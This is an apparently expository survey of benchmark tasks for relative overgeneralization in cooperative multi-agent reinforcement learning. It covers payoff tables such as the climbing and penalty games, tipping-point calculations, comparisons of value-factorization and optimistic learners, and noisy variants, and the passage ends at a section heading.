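# Benchmark tasks for coordination failure in multi-agent reinforcement learning

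## Why learning agents settle for the safe outcome

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents (programs, robots or simulated characters) learn by trial and error in the same environment. They can have trouble learning to cooperate when a task rewards joint action and punishes any agent that attempts it alone. Suppose two hunters meet a dangerous animal. If both attack, they kill it and eat well. If only one attacks, the animal mauls the attacker and the pair ends up worse off than if neither had attacked. Attacking together is the best plan, but the hunters don't know this beforehand and cannot talk, and each starts by trying things more or less at random. Most attacks then end badly because the other hunter is usually doing something else. Both hunters give up attacking, and after that they have little chance of discovering that a joint attack would go well.

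The *state* is the situation at a given moment, such as where the hunters and the animal stand. A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the *joint action* is the combination of all the agents' actions. After each joint action, the environment moves to a new state and gives each agent a numerical reward. In a fully cooperative task the agents have a *shared reward*, meaning each receives the same number in full, so a mauling also counts against the hunter who stayed back. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, and the *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, though many algorithms give later rewards less weight.

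An *equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) points out that when agents share a reward, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, because no change can improve on it. Poorer joint policies can be equilibria too. Two hunters who both stay back are at an equilibrium, because either one would be mauled if it attacked alone. The joint attack is the *coordinated optimum* of the hunt, and staying back is its *safe equilibrium*, a poorer outcome that no agent can improve alone and that loses less reward when a partner errs.

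### The failure in one small table

*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reduces the problem to a single decision. There is only one state, two agents each choose A, B or C, and both receive the number in the payoff-table cell for their pair of choices.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
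| **Agent 1 plays A** | +3 | −6 | −6 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | −6 | 0 | 0 |

The coordinated optimum is for both agents to play A. The reward of −6 is a *solo penalty* of size P = 6, which an agent receives for attempting the coordinated action without enough partners.

At the start of training, both agents choose at random, so each faces each of its partner's three actions a third of the time. Agent 1's average reward is (3 − 6 − 6)/3 = −3 for A and (−6 + 0 + 0)/3 = −2 for either B or C. The safe actions, B and C, average below zero because both agents receive the penalty when only the partner chooses A. Agent 2 has the same averages, so both agents learn to avoid A, even though choosing it together would give them the highest reward in the table.

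The loss then becomes hard to reverse. Suppose each agent now plays B except on 10% of steps (its *exploration rate*), when it picks one of the three actions at random. Each agent therefore plays A on only one step in thirty, so the average reward for A falls to −5.7 while the average for B rises to −0.2, widening the gap from one point to 5.5. The reward of +3, which is the only evidence in A's favour, occurs only when both agents try A on the same step, about once in 900 steps.

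Once both agents have stopped favouring A, no exploration rate is high enough to make A look like the better choice to an agent that learns from average payoffs. Zhu and colleagues calculate that A earns less on average than the best alternative whenever the partner plays it less than 40% of the time, and even an agent that acts entirely at random plays it only a third of the time. A few early joint plays of A may still lead a pair to the optimum by chance, which is one reason to repeat an experiment over several *seeds*, independent training runs that differ only in their random numbers.

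The estimates are accurate, because A is worth −3 with a partner who acts at random. But the learners wrongly judge A by that figure, when it is worth +3 with a partner who has also learned to play A. In this error, called *relative overgeneralization*, learners prefer an action that does fairly well with many partner actions over the one that does best with the right partner action.

A penalty strengthens the effect, but the effect can arise without one. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, give a payoff table with no negative numbers. The agents earn 10 if both play *a*, 0 if only one does, and between 5 and 7 for the four combinations of *b* and *c*. With a partner that chooses at random, *a* averages 3.3 and *c* averages 4.3, so the agents drift towards both playing *c*, which earns 7.

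Wei and Luke also remark that the failure needs at least three actions per agent. A little algebra shows why. Suppose there are only two actions, A and B. Let the shared reward be *a* when both play A and *b* when both play B, with *a* the larger; let it be *x* when only agent 1 plays A and *y* when only agent 2 does. Against a random partner, agent 1 drops A only if *a* + *x* < *b* + *y*, and agent 2 only if *a* + *y* < *b* + *x*. Adding the two inequalities gives *a* < *b*, which is false. At least one agent therefore keeps A, and the other then has a reason to come back to it. Extra safe actions remove this protection by giving the partner more ways to be doing something else: with nine safe actions in place of two, A would average −5.1 against a random partner and each safe action −0.6. (The algebra depends on the shared reward. Where agents have separate rewards two actions are enough,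 and game theorists call the safer choice risk-dominant.)

### Where the term comes from

The term "relative overgeneralization" comes from evolutionary computation. A cooperative coevolutionary algorithm splits a problem into parts, breeds a separate population of candidates for each part, and scores a candidate by combining it with candidates from the other populations. In *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, Wiegand (2003) showed that in general such algorithms do not find the best complete solution, the "ideal partnership". Wiegand modelled two infinitely large populations in which every candidate meets every possible partner and takes the average result as its score. Even without sampling error or noise, the populations could settle on a suboptimal solution. A broad, low peak attracted them more than a tall, narrow one, because candidates on the broad peak scored respectably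 with many partners. Wiegand defined relative overgeneralization as this pull towards regions where many strategies do well relative to the partner.

That result rules out a simple lack of data as the explanation for the learners' failure on the benchmarks. It also suggests a remedy. The anonymous draft *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* recounts a later proof by Liviu Panait that the populations do converge to the optimum if each candidate's score is its best result with any partner, selection is by tournament, and there is only one optimum. Panait, Luke and Wiegand (2006), in *Biasing Coevolutionary Search for Optimal Multiagent Behaviors*, traced the problem to the game-theoretic nature of these algorithms and proposed biasing the search to counter it.

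Wei and Luke extended the analysis to reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions take the place of a population's candidates. They suggest that the field had paid the problem little attention because its usual test problems offered so few actions, whereas a coevolving population may hold a practically unlimited number of candidates. Matignon and colleagues use a related term from reinforcement learning, the *shadowed equilibrium*. An equilibrium is shadowed by another if some agent that deviates alone from it can earn less than the lowest payoff from any lone deviation from the other. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the shadowed equilibrium as a feature of the game and relative overgeneralization as the learners' response to it.

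### Four families of learner

Algorithms for cooperative tasks differ in how much a partner's poor actions lower the estimated value of a good action.

An *independent learner* learns from its own actions and the reward, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. In independent Q-learning each agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return to expect after taking action a in state s. When a step brings reward r and a new state s′, the agent shifts its estimate by a fraction α, the learning rate:

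Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, u)]

Here the maximum runs over the agent's next actions u, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards. In a one-state table this amounts to a running average of rewards, so the arithmetic above applies directly. The method remains in use because it requires few estimates. In an example from Matignon and colleagues, seven agents with six actions each need 42 estimates per state in total, while a learner that tracked joint actions would need 6⁷, or 279,936.

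An *optimistic learner* gives less weight to bad outcomes because it assumes its partners will improve. Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000, changes an estimate only when the new figure is higher, so a single joint play of A fixes A's value at +3 permanently. Hysteretic Q-learning lowers its estimates with a smaller learning rate than it uses to raise them. Lenient learners ignore most low rewards at first, and fewer as they try an action more often. Optimistic learners can overvalue an action when rewards are noisy, since a high reward may be luck. Matignon and colleagues note that distributed Q-learning is proven to find optimal policies in deterministic cooperative tasks but may miss them when rewards or transitions are random.

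*Value factorization* builds the estimated value of a joint action out of one estimate per agent, so that each agent can choose by itself once training is over. VDN (value-decomposition networks) adds the agents' estimates together. QMIX combines them with a more flexible function, on the condition that raising one agent's estimate never lowers the joint value. Neither method can represent the table above, because the table has a *non-monotonic payoff*, meaning that an agent's better action depends on what the others do at the same moment. A is better than B if the partner plays A and worse otherwise, but under QMIX's condition the action with the higher individual estimate must be at least as good in both cases. If all nine joint actions are equally frequent, VDN's least-squares fit to the table assigns −3.67 to both agents playing A, the lowest of the nine values, although the true reward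 is +3. *CURO* (2022), a paper on training agents through a sequence of easier tasks, cites earlier evidence that both methods are prone to relative overgeneralization in practice.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, in whatever direction raises the expected return. Many of them train with a central critic, which receives every agent's action during training and estimates the value of the joint action. The critic can in principle learn that joint A is worth +3, but *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (Wei, Wicke and colleagues, 2018) shows why this need not solve the problem. The gradient for one agent weights each of its actions by the joint value averaged over the other agents' policies, which brings the averaging back. MADDPG, a well-known method of this kind, has a critic for joint actions, but when it updates one agent, it draws the partners' actions from a store of past experience.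 The critic may therefore have the right value for joint A while the policy update seldom uses it. The experiments in *CURO* also found the failure in policy-gradient methods.

### Failures that look similar

A team can score badly on a cooperative task without having settled for the safe outcome, because at least three other difficulties can lead to a similar score.

In *miscoordination*, agents fail to settle on the same one of several equally good optima. Wei and Luke give an example in which two agents each choose action *a* or *b*, earning 10 if they match and 0 if they don't. Both actions average 5 against a random partner, so neither agent undervalues either action. In relative overgeneralization, the agents may agree, but on a suboptimal action. The two problems therefore need different remedies. Distributed Q-learning needs a separate rule for ties, under which an agent keeps its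 current choice until another action has a strictly higher estimate. That rule would not help an agent that had already ranked A last.

Partners also change as they learn. Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct while their behaviour is fixed and incorrect while they are learning. Exploration adds to this instability. Matignon and colleagues calculate that if each of n agents explores at rate ε, at least one of them is exploring on a share 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ of the steps. For ten agents exploring at 10%, that is about 65%. Learning and exploration by partners make relative overgeneralization worse but do not cause it, since A still averages −3 against −2 when the partner's policy is fixed at uniformly random play.

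Sparse reward is the easiest of the three to confuse with it. When a task rewards only a rare achievement, a learner may never receive the reward and so can't learn from it. In the table, two agents choosing at random both play A once in nine steps on average, so the reward is not rare at first. They receive the +3 repeatedly, but the penalties outweigh it. Late in training the two conditions look alike, because the agents have learned to avoid A and joint A has become rare. A *zero-penalty control*, the same task with the solo penalty removed, can distinguish them. Without the penalty, A averages +1 against 0 for the other actions, so independent learners have good reason to keep choosing it. Removing the penalty would not help agents that had never received the reward.

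Ordinary team tasks mix these causes, and separate learners may not reach a good joint solution even when one exists. Garrido-Merchán observes that treating a shared-reward game as a single decision over joint actions preserves the optimal value but loses the information about which optimal action each agent will select. To study relative overgeneralization by itself, researchers need a task with a coordinated optimum they know in advance and a penalty they can raise, lower or remove.

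## Payoff tables: the climbing game, the penalty game and their descendants

In a payoff table, the coordinated optimum is the largest entry, and the penalty can be changed by editing a few entries. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the climbing game and the penalty game, two payoff tables that later benchmarks adopted. In both games, two agents simultaneously choose among three actions and receive the same reward.

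### The climbing game

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Two joint actions in this table are equilibria. When both agents play A, the reward is 11, and an agent that switches alone lowers it to 0 or −30. When both play B, the reward is 7, and switching alone lowers it to 6 at best. Joint A is the coordinated optimum and joint B is the safe equilibrium, although B is only comparatively safe, since the reward is −30 if one agent plays B and the other plays A.

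Learners usually start at neither equilibrium. Against a partner that picks at random, C has by far the best average for both agents (3.7 for agent 1 and 1.7 for agent 2, while A and B average between −5.7 and −7.7), so both drift to C and earn 5. Once agent 1 has settled on C, agent 2 can raise the reward to 6 by switching to B. Once agent 2 has settled on B, agent 1 can raise it to 7 by switching to B as well. The climb stops there because getting from 7 to 11 requires both agents to change to A on the same step, and if only one does, the pair loses 30.

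Each of the two upward steps also requires a partner that explores very little. Suppose agent 1 deviates from C in a fraction q of rounds, playing A half of those times and B the other half. Then B gives agent 2 an average payoff of 6 − 17.5q and C gives it 5 − 5q, so B looks better only if q is below 8%. For the second step, agent 2 must deviate from B in fewer than 5.4% of rounds. Learners whose exploration fades slowly can therefore stay at a payoff of 5, and then 6, for a long time, and a run that stops early may end at one of these payoffs.

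### The penalty game

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 10 | 0 | −P |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | −P | 0 | 10 |

The penalty game has two equally good optima, where both agents choose A or both choose C, and a third equilibrium worth 2, where both choose B. The pair receives the penalty when one agent chooses A and the other chooses C, so the agents have to settle on the same optimum as well as weigh the risk of trying for either.

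Against a partner that plays uniformly at random, A and C each average (10 − P)/3 and B averages 2/3, so B looks best once P exceeds 8. But if the partner has stopped playing C, A beats B whenever the partner plays A more than one time in six, regardless of P. The penalty therefore hurts coordination early in learning, before the agents have settled on A or C.

Claus and Boutilier varied P between 0 and 100 and averaged 100 trials. The closer P was to zero, the more often the pair reached one of the optima. At P = 100, they judged convergence on joint B virtually certain. Their published curves are for *joint action learners*, which keep a separate estimate for each of the nine joint actions and count how often the partner has chosen each of its actions. The extra knowledge helped surprisingly little, because such a learner picks an action by weighting its joint estimates by the partner's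 past frequencies, which gives roughly the average that an independent learner would have computed directly. As a remedy, they proposed more optimistic ways of exploring.

### The tipping point

For tables with a single coordinated action, a few lines of algebra show how often a partner must play it before it looks worthwhile. Let both agents receive R if both play the coordinated action A, −P if only one does, and S if neither does. If the partner plays A with probability p, then A earns on average

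pR − (1 − p)P

and a safe action earns

−pP + (1 − p)S.

The penalty appears in the second line because the reward is shared. A is the better choice when p(R + P) > (1 − p)(S + P), which rearranges to

p > (S + P)/(R + S + 2P).

On the +3/−6 table of the previous section, this gives 6/15, or 40%, which matches the figure Zhu and colleagues calculated. On a table with 8 for joint A, −12 for a lone A and 0 otherwise, it gives 12/32, or 37.5%. For the choice between A and B in the climbing game, it gives 37/78, or about 47%.

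As long as R is larger than S, the tipping point stays below one half, and it approaches one half as P grows. Beyond a certain size, then, a bigger penalty hardly moves it: on the 8/−12 table, raising P a hundredfold takes the tipping point from 37.5% to 49.8%. (In stag hunts with separate rewards only the lone agent pays, and the corresponding figure, (S + P)/(R + P), goes all the way to 1.)

An agent that explores uniformly over k actions plays A with probability 1/k. If S is 0, that falls short of the tipping point when

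P > R/(k − 2).

With three actions, the penalty has to exceed the reward to cause the failure, but with ten, an eighth of the reward is enough. With two actions no penalty is large enough, which is consistent with Wei and Luke's remark that the failure needs at least three. A positive safe payoff reduces the penalty required. Once S exceeds R/(k − 1), learners drop A even at P = 0, so a zero-penalty control is informative only when the safe payoff is low.

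Now let there be n agents, each of whom plays A independently with probability p, and suppose the team earns R only if all of them play it. One agent's choice then makes a difference in just two cases: when all its partners play A, so that it completes the attempt, and when none of them does, so that it would start an attempt alone. Otherwise the team loses P whatever the agent does. A is better when

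(p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹ > (S + P)/(R + P).

For the 8/−12 payoffs, the tipping point rises from 37.5% with two agents to 43.6% with three and 47.4% with six. Adding agents has a much larger effect under uniform exploration. With S = 0, the trap appears when P > R/((k − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1), a threshold of just R/31 for six agents with three actions. With two actions, A is still ahead on average, but its lead shrinks to (R − S)/2ⁿ⁻¹. For six agents on the 8/−12 payoffs, that lead is 0.25, which a little bad luck early in training could easily hide.

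Extra agents have the opposite effect when any two of them are enough to earn R. The condition becomes (n − 1)p/(1 − p) > (S + P)/(R + P), because there are more partners who might join in. With the 8/−12 payoffs, a third agent lowers the tipping point from 37.5% to 23%, which random play over three actions already exceeds. The number of agents alone is therefore a poor guide to a task's difficulty, which depends at least as much on how many agents a successful attempt requires.

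### What VDN and QMIX learned on the 8/−12 table

The 8/−12 table comes from *QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019), which used it to compare value factorization methods. The exploration rate stayed at 1 for all 20,000 training steps, so both agents always acted at random and every joint action came up about equally often. Joint A occurred some 2,200 times, so no method could fail for lack of data about it. In ordinary training, agents soon stop choosing A if the method undervalues it, and it is then unclear whether the method could not represent the right values or lacked the data to learn them.

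| Joint action | True reward | VDN's estimate | QMIX's estimate | QTRAN's summed estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 8 | −5.42 | −8.08 | 8.00 |
| Only one plays A | −12 | −4.70 to −3.87 | −8.08 | 1.92 to 6.13 |
| Neither plays A | 0 | −3.63 to −3.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.23 |

The VDN and QMIX agents both end up choosing safe actions, for a reward of 0. VDN does so because it fits an additive function to the table, and when every cell counts equally, the closest such function ranks each agent's actions by their average rewards. VDN therefore drops A under the same condition as an independent learner. The exact additive fit gives −6.22 to joint A and −3.56 to a pair of safe actions, and VDN's trained values were fairly close to these.

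Once QMIX ranks A below the safe actions, its built-in condition prevents it from assigning a higher value when both agents choose A than when only one does. The best remaining fit gives all five cells that contain A their average, (8 − 48)/5 = −8, which is close to the −8.08 that QMIX learned.

Son and colleagues treat the experiment as a comparison of expressive power alone, which seems right for VDN but not quite right for QMIX. Consider a function that ranks A first, with 8 for joint A and −6 for the other eight cells. It satisfies QMIX's condition, and its total squared error is 288, compared with 320 for the solution near which QMIX settled. QMIX can therefore represent the correct choice on this table and would fit the data better if it did. Training led it to a different solution, probably because A has the lower average payoff at the start. Full exploration rules out missing data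 as the cause, but it doesn't rule out the training procedure.

*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different table, in which joint B earns 3 and joint C earns 5. The paper calculates that the lowest mean squared error possible under QMIX's condition is 45.56 if A ranks first and 36.22 if A ranks last, so even a perfect training procedure would lead both agents to choose C.

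QTRAN avoids the problem by keeping a separate, unrestricted estimate of the joint value. The agents' own estimates have to add up to that value only at the joint action the agents would choose, and elsewhere they may add up to more. The summed estimate of 6.13 when only one agent plays A is far too high, but it is still below the 8 for both playing A, so both agents choose A.

Son and colleagues also generated 310 three-by-three tables with random entries between 0 and 1. QTRAN found the best joint action in every one. VDN and QMIX both matched it in 114 tables and fell equally short of it in 177. In the remaining 19 their results differed, and QMIX did better in 14. Restricted factorizations can therefore miss the optimum even when nobody has deliberately added a penalty to the table.

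It is less clear how much this matters in ordinary training, because full exploration is a hard test for a method limited to simple functions. In another task, ten agents each chose a level of resource use from 0 to 9, and the reward peaked when their weighted total hit a target. VDN and QMIX both reached the peak when the exploration rate fell during training, but did much worse when it stayed at 1. As the rate falls, the data cluster around what the agents currently do, and a simple function may fit well enough there. When Son and colleagues added a second peak that was lower but broader, both methods ended with a poorer result even when the exploration rate fell.

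### Six agents and 729 joint actions

*The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2019) extended both of the 1998 games to six agents with three actions each. In its climb game, the team earns 6 if everyone plays A, 0 if only some do, and 3 if nobody does. Although this version has no negative rewards and no intermediate steps to climb, agents can still get stuck on the lower reward of 3. By the formula for n agents, A is the better choice only if each partner plays it more than 46.5% of the time, and a random partner plays it a third of the time.

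They trained small networks on 100,000 random joint actions and checked which joint action each network ranked first. One group of models summed separate estimates, one per agent (as in VDN), per pair of agents or per group of three. A second group trained each estimate separately to predict the whole reward, which amounts to independent learning when each estimate covers one agent. They also trained a single network with one output for each of the 729 joint actions.

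Only the sum over all 15 pairs ranked joint A first. The single network could represent any payoff table, but it was trained on each joint action only about 137 times and did not learn joint A's value in time. The sum over all 20 groups of three had a lower average error than the sum over pairs (0.17 against 0.25) but assigned joint A a large negative value. An exact least-squares fit shows the same reversal, valuing joint A at about 3.2 with pairs and −0.7 with groups of three, so the reversal was not just an accident of training. Because joint A is only one of 729 cells, a model can be more accurate on average and still pick the wrong joint action.

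The penalty game was harder still. The team earned 6 if all six agents played A or all played C, 3 if all played B, −6 for a mixture of A and C without any B, and 0 otherwise. None of the factorizations found either optimum. VDN selected a joint action worth 3, and the sum over pairs, the only method that had succeeded on the climb game, selected one worth 0. The single network did best, averaging 0.9 below the optimum.

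### Nine algorithms on the original tables

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) evaluates nine algorithms on the two original games, with five seeds each. Each episode repeats the same game 25 times, so in the climbing game perfect play returns 275, and the return is 175 if both agents always choose B.

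| Algorithm | Average return, climbing game | Runs at 11 per step | Runs at 7 | Runs at 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL (independent Q-learning) | 195 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| COMA | 185 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| VDN | 175 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| QMIX | 175 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| IA2C, IPPO, MAA2C and MAPPO, each | 175 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| MADDPG | 170 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The last three columns are a reconstruction. If every run was repeating a single joint action when the researchers evaluated it, only one split of the five runs reproduces each published average and its spread. (This also requires the published "95% confidence intervals" to be plain standard deviations, which they match to the second decimal.)

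On this reconstruction, 5 of the 45 runs found the coordinated optimum. Independent Q-learning has the best average, but it leads QMIX only because one more of its runs scored 11 instead of 7, which is far too small a difference to rank them. QMIX and IPPO, an independent policy-gradient method, both average 175, but IPPO reached joint B every time, while QMIX's runs ranged from 5 to 11. Eight runs had not completed the climb when evaluated. Seven of those used algorithms that were given a tenth of the training steps because they reuse stored experience.

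MAA2C and MAPPO, which have central critics, showed no visible difference from their independent counterparts, IA2C and IPPO. This isn't surprising, since those critics estimate the value of a state and ignore the joint action, and a payoff table has only one state.

In the penalty game at P = 0, eight algorithms had a perfect return of 250 and MADDPG had 249.98, so choosing between two optima is evidently not an obstacle in itself. At P = 25, IQL, IA2C and IPPO all returned exactly 50, which means both agents played B on every step of every run. Papoudakis and colleagues tested penalties of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and describe the game as harder the larger the penalty. But B begins to look best to an agent exploring at random at P = 8, so even their smallest positive penalty is about three times that threshold. Penalties between about 5 and 15 would probably distinguish the algorithms better.

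### Random tables with many agents

The answer to a fixed table is also known in advance, so designers may tune a method to it. Tao and colleagues (April 2026) therefore generate their *risk-reward games* at random. Each agent draws a random reward for every action. If all agents pick matching actions, the team earns the sum of their rewards; otherwise it loses that sum, so an action that can earn a lot can also lose a lot. The generator then shuffles each agent's action labels so that matching actions no longer share a label.

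That rule alone does not drive agents away from the most rewarding action. In Tao and colleagues' three-by-three example, matches earn 3, 5 and 7, and mismatches earn between −4 and −6. Against a random partner, the three actions average −2, −1.67 and −1.33, so the most rewarding action also looks best. The problem appears as the table grows and matches become rare. With three agents and five actions, each extra point of an agent's own reward for an action lowers that action's average by 0.92, so exploring agents learn to prefer the actions with the smallest possible losses.

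The experiments used five random games at each of three sizes:

| Agents | Actions each | Joint actions | Joint actions with a positive reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 125 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,125 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 32,768 | 8 |

At the smallest size, QMIX ended close to the lowest positive reward. QTRAN and Weighted QMIX, a variant that gives less weight to errors on inferior joint actions, earned intermediate rewards. MRVF (multi-round value factorization), the method Tao and colleagues propose, found the best joint action in every game. With five agents and five actions, the existing methods rarely earned a positive reward, while MRVF still usually found the optimum. At the largest size, MRVF also struggled but still did better than the other methods.

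MRVF repeatedly fits a QMIX-style function. After each round, it subtracts the value of the chosen joint action from every entry in the table and replaces negative results with zero. On the version of the 8/−12 table with the extra 3 and 5, the first round picks the joint action worth 5. Subtracting 5 leaves zeros everywhere except for a 3 at joint A, which the second round should easily find. This addresses the penalty directly, because a −12 next to the optimum becomes 0.

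The largest games are weak evidence about relative overgeneralization. Random play in these games earns a positive reward about once in 4,100 plays, so sparse reward could explain the failures just as well. A control with the penalty set to zero would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Choosing exactly two out of six

In the *top-K selection game* from *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, February 2026), each of six agents privately sees its own random number between 0 and 1 and decides whether to act. The team earns +1 if the agents that act are exactly the two with the highest numbers, and −1 otherwise.

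Agents that cannot communicate do badly at this even with ideal training. If all six use the same rule, their best rule is to act whenever their number exceeds 2/3. Exactly two of them then act with probability 15 × (1/3)² × (2/3)⁴, or 0.329. The existing methods' success rates ranged from 23% (QMIX) to 45% (deep coordination graphs). Action-Graph Policies, the method Gupta and colleagues propose, succeeded 95.7% of the time.

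They attribute the 45% to random variation and side effects of training. A simpler explanation is that agents in a deep coordination graph exchange messages before they act, so the ceiling of 0.329 does not apply to them. It does not apply to Action-Graph Policies either, because each agent receives a summary computed from all agents' observations. When Gupta and colleagues cut the links between agents, success fell to about the level of the independent methods.

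A second version adds an *anti-coordination penalty* of 0.5 whenever two agents whose numbers lie within 0.1 of each other both act. Gupta and colleagues intend it to induce relative overgeneralization, and they report a substantial drop for the existing methods and about 96% success for their own. The game is an odd test of that failure, and mainly tests whether agents can share information before they act. A team that does nothing still gets −1, so there is no safe equilibrium. In 47% of draws the two highest numbers are within 0.1 of each other, so the correct pair incurs the penalty too. Most of the existing methods also already fail on the version without the penalty, which serves as a zero-penalty control.

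### What a single decision leaves out

Castellini and colleagues argue that success on one-step games does not guarantee success on longer tasks, and that a limitation found in a one-step game would be even greater in the corresponding longer one. The first claim is safe. The second holds for what a function can represent, but it is less certain for how agents behave, because a longer task may give them information that is missing from a payoff table. A hunter who sees a partner standing next to the animal has good reason to expect help. For that hunter, p may be far above 1/k, and attacking may look worthwhile even if it would look foolish in the one-step game.

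Longer tasks can also make coordination harder. Two agents may need many steps to reach a place where they can act jointly, and random movement seldom brings them there together. A learner that expects a penalty at the end of the route may also start avoiding the route itself. The tipping-point formula includes neither effect, so it can't predict how large a penalty a gridworld needs. Repeating a table 25 times, as Papoudakis and colleagues did, doesn't reproduce these effects, because their agents received the same observation at every step.

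In the fixed tables, a given joint action always brings the same reward, so distributed Q-learning can solve the climbing game and the 8/−12 table without learning anything about the partner. Noisy versions of the climbing game make this method unreliable.

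## A firefighting gridworld that adds noise to the climbing game

Fixed rewards make optimistic learners such as distributed Q-learning look more capable than they are. In the climbing game, if an agent plays A and earns less than 11, its partner must have chosen a different action, so the agent is right to ignore the low reward. When rewards are noisy, a low reward may also result from chance, and the agent cannot reliably tell the two causes apart.

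### The noisy climbing games

*Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Kapetanakis and Kudenko, 2002) introduced two noisy versions of the climbing game. In the partially stochastic version, the reward when both agents choose B is either 14 or 0 with equal probability, instead of always 7, and the other entries stay the same. In the fully stochastic version, every joint action gives one of two equally likely rewards. Wei and Luke give the following payoffs, shown here with the agents swapped to match the earlier table.

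| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 12 or 10 | 5 or −65 | 5 or −5 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 5 or −65 | 14 or 0 | 5 or −5 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | 8 or −8 | 12 or 0 | 10 or 0 |

Each pair of amounts averages to the original entry, so joint A is still the coordinated optimum.

Suppose two agents that remember only the best outcome of each action play the partially stochastic game, choosing actions at random at first. They both choose B in one round out of nine on average, and half the time this gives a reward of 14, so they have a 99.7% chance of getting a 14 within 100 rounds. They then value B at 14, A at 11 at most, and C at 6 at most. These values never fall, so both agents keep playing B and get an average reward of 7. Agents that average their rewards do no better, because the noise doesn't change the averages, which still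 favour C at the start.

To do well, an agent has to treat the same reward differently depending on its cause. It should ignore a reward of 0 after playing A, because that means its partner played C. But a reward of 0 after playing B may be due to chance, since joint B yields 14 or 0 with equal probability, and an agent that ignores those zeros will estimate joint B's value as 14.

Hysteretic Q-learning lowers its estimates at a fraction *h* of the rate at which it raises them. While both agents play B, the estimate for B settles where the upward and downward corrections balance, at 14/(1 + *h*). With *h* = 0.1 that is 12.7, which is above the reward of 11 for joint A, and it drops below 11 only if *h* exceeds 0.27. But against a partner that chooses at random, both agents rank A above C only if *h* is below 0.14. No value of *h* meets both conditions, although a pair may still settle on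 joint A by chance.

Wei and Luke ran each method 10,000 times on each game, after tuning it to that game, and counted the runs that ended at joint A:

| Learner | Fixed rewards | Partially stochastic | Fully stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 1,661 | 1,820 | 1,763 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 10,000 | 2,821 | 3,874 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 10,000 | 7,454 | 2,558 |
| FMQ | 9,956 | 9,857 | 3,894 |
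| SOoN | 10,000 | 9,995 | 8,723 |
| Lenient learning | 9,999 | 9,930 | 9,016 |

With fixed rewards, the last five methods are nearly indistinguishable. With fully stochastic rewards, their success rates range from 26% to 90%.

Distributed Q-learning might have done even worse without the tuning. Its best exploration rate on the partially stochastic game was zero, probably because agents that don't explore have fewer chances to see a 14. In *A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat ran 500 trials on that game. Distributed Q-learning found joint A only 7% of the time, against 60% for hysteretic Q-learning.

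FMQ (frequency maximum Q-value) is Kapetanakis and Kudenko's own method. It scores an action by its average reward plus *c* × *F* × *R*, where *R* is the highest reward the action has brought, *F* is the share of attempts that brought it, and *c* is a weight. If *c* = 10 and the partner always matches the agent's choice, A scores 11 + 10 × 1 × 11 = 121 in the partially stochastic game, while B scores only 7 + 10 × ½ × 14 = 77 because it brings its highest reward only half the time. In the fully stochastic game, A also brings its highest reward only half the time, so its score falls to 11 + 10 × ½ × 12 = 71, below B's 77. A follow-up paper, *Learning to Coordinate Using Commitment Sequences in Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (2005), confirms that the method failed in fully stochastic environments. Matignon and colleagues changed the score to a weighted mean of the average and the highest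 reward, with *F* as the weight, which raised success on the fully stochastic game from 21% to 35%. SOoN ("Swing between Optimistic or Neutral") is a later and more elaborate method of the same kind.

Lenient learning does best on the fully stochastic game because its optimism fades, so its estimates move from an action's best result towards its average. The right amount of leniency still depends on the noise. Wei and Luke's leniency setting worked best at 10 million for the fixed game, 1,000 for the partially stochastic game and 10 for the fully stochastic one, and an agent in an unfamiliar task would not know which to use. Exploring for too long can also cause failure. In one of their runs on the fully stochastic game, both agents ranked A first after about 2,000 steps, but they kept exploring after their leniency had worn off, and the resulting penalties made them switch to C by about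 step 2,500. Wei and Luke reduced this problem by making the agents stop exploring abruptly at a set point.

### The Apprentice Firemen Game

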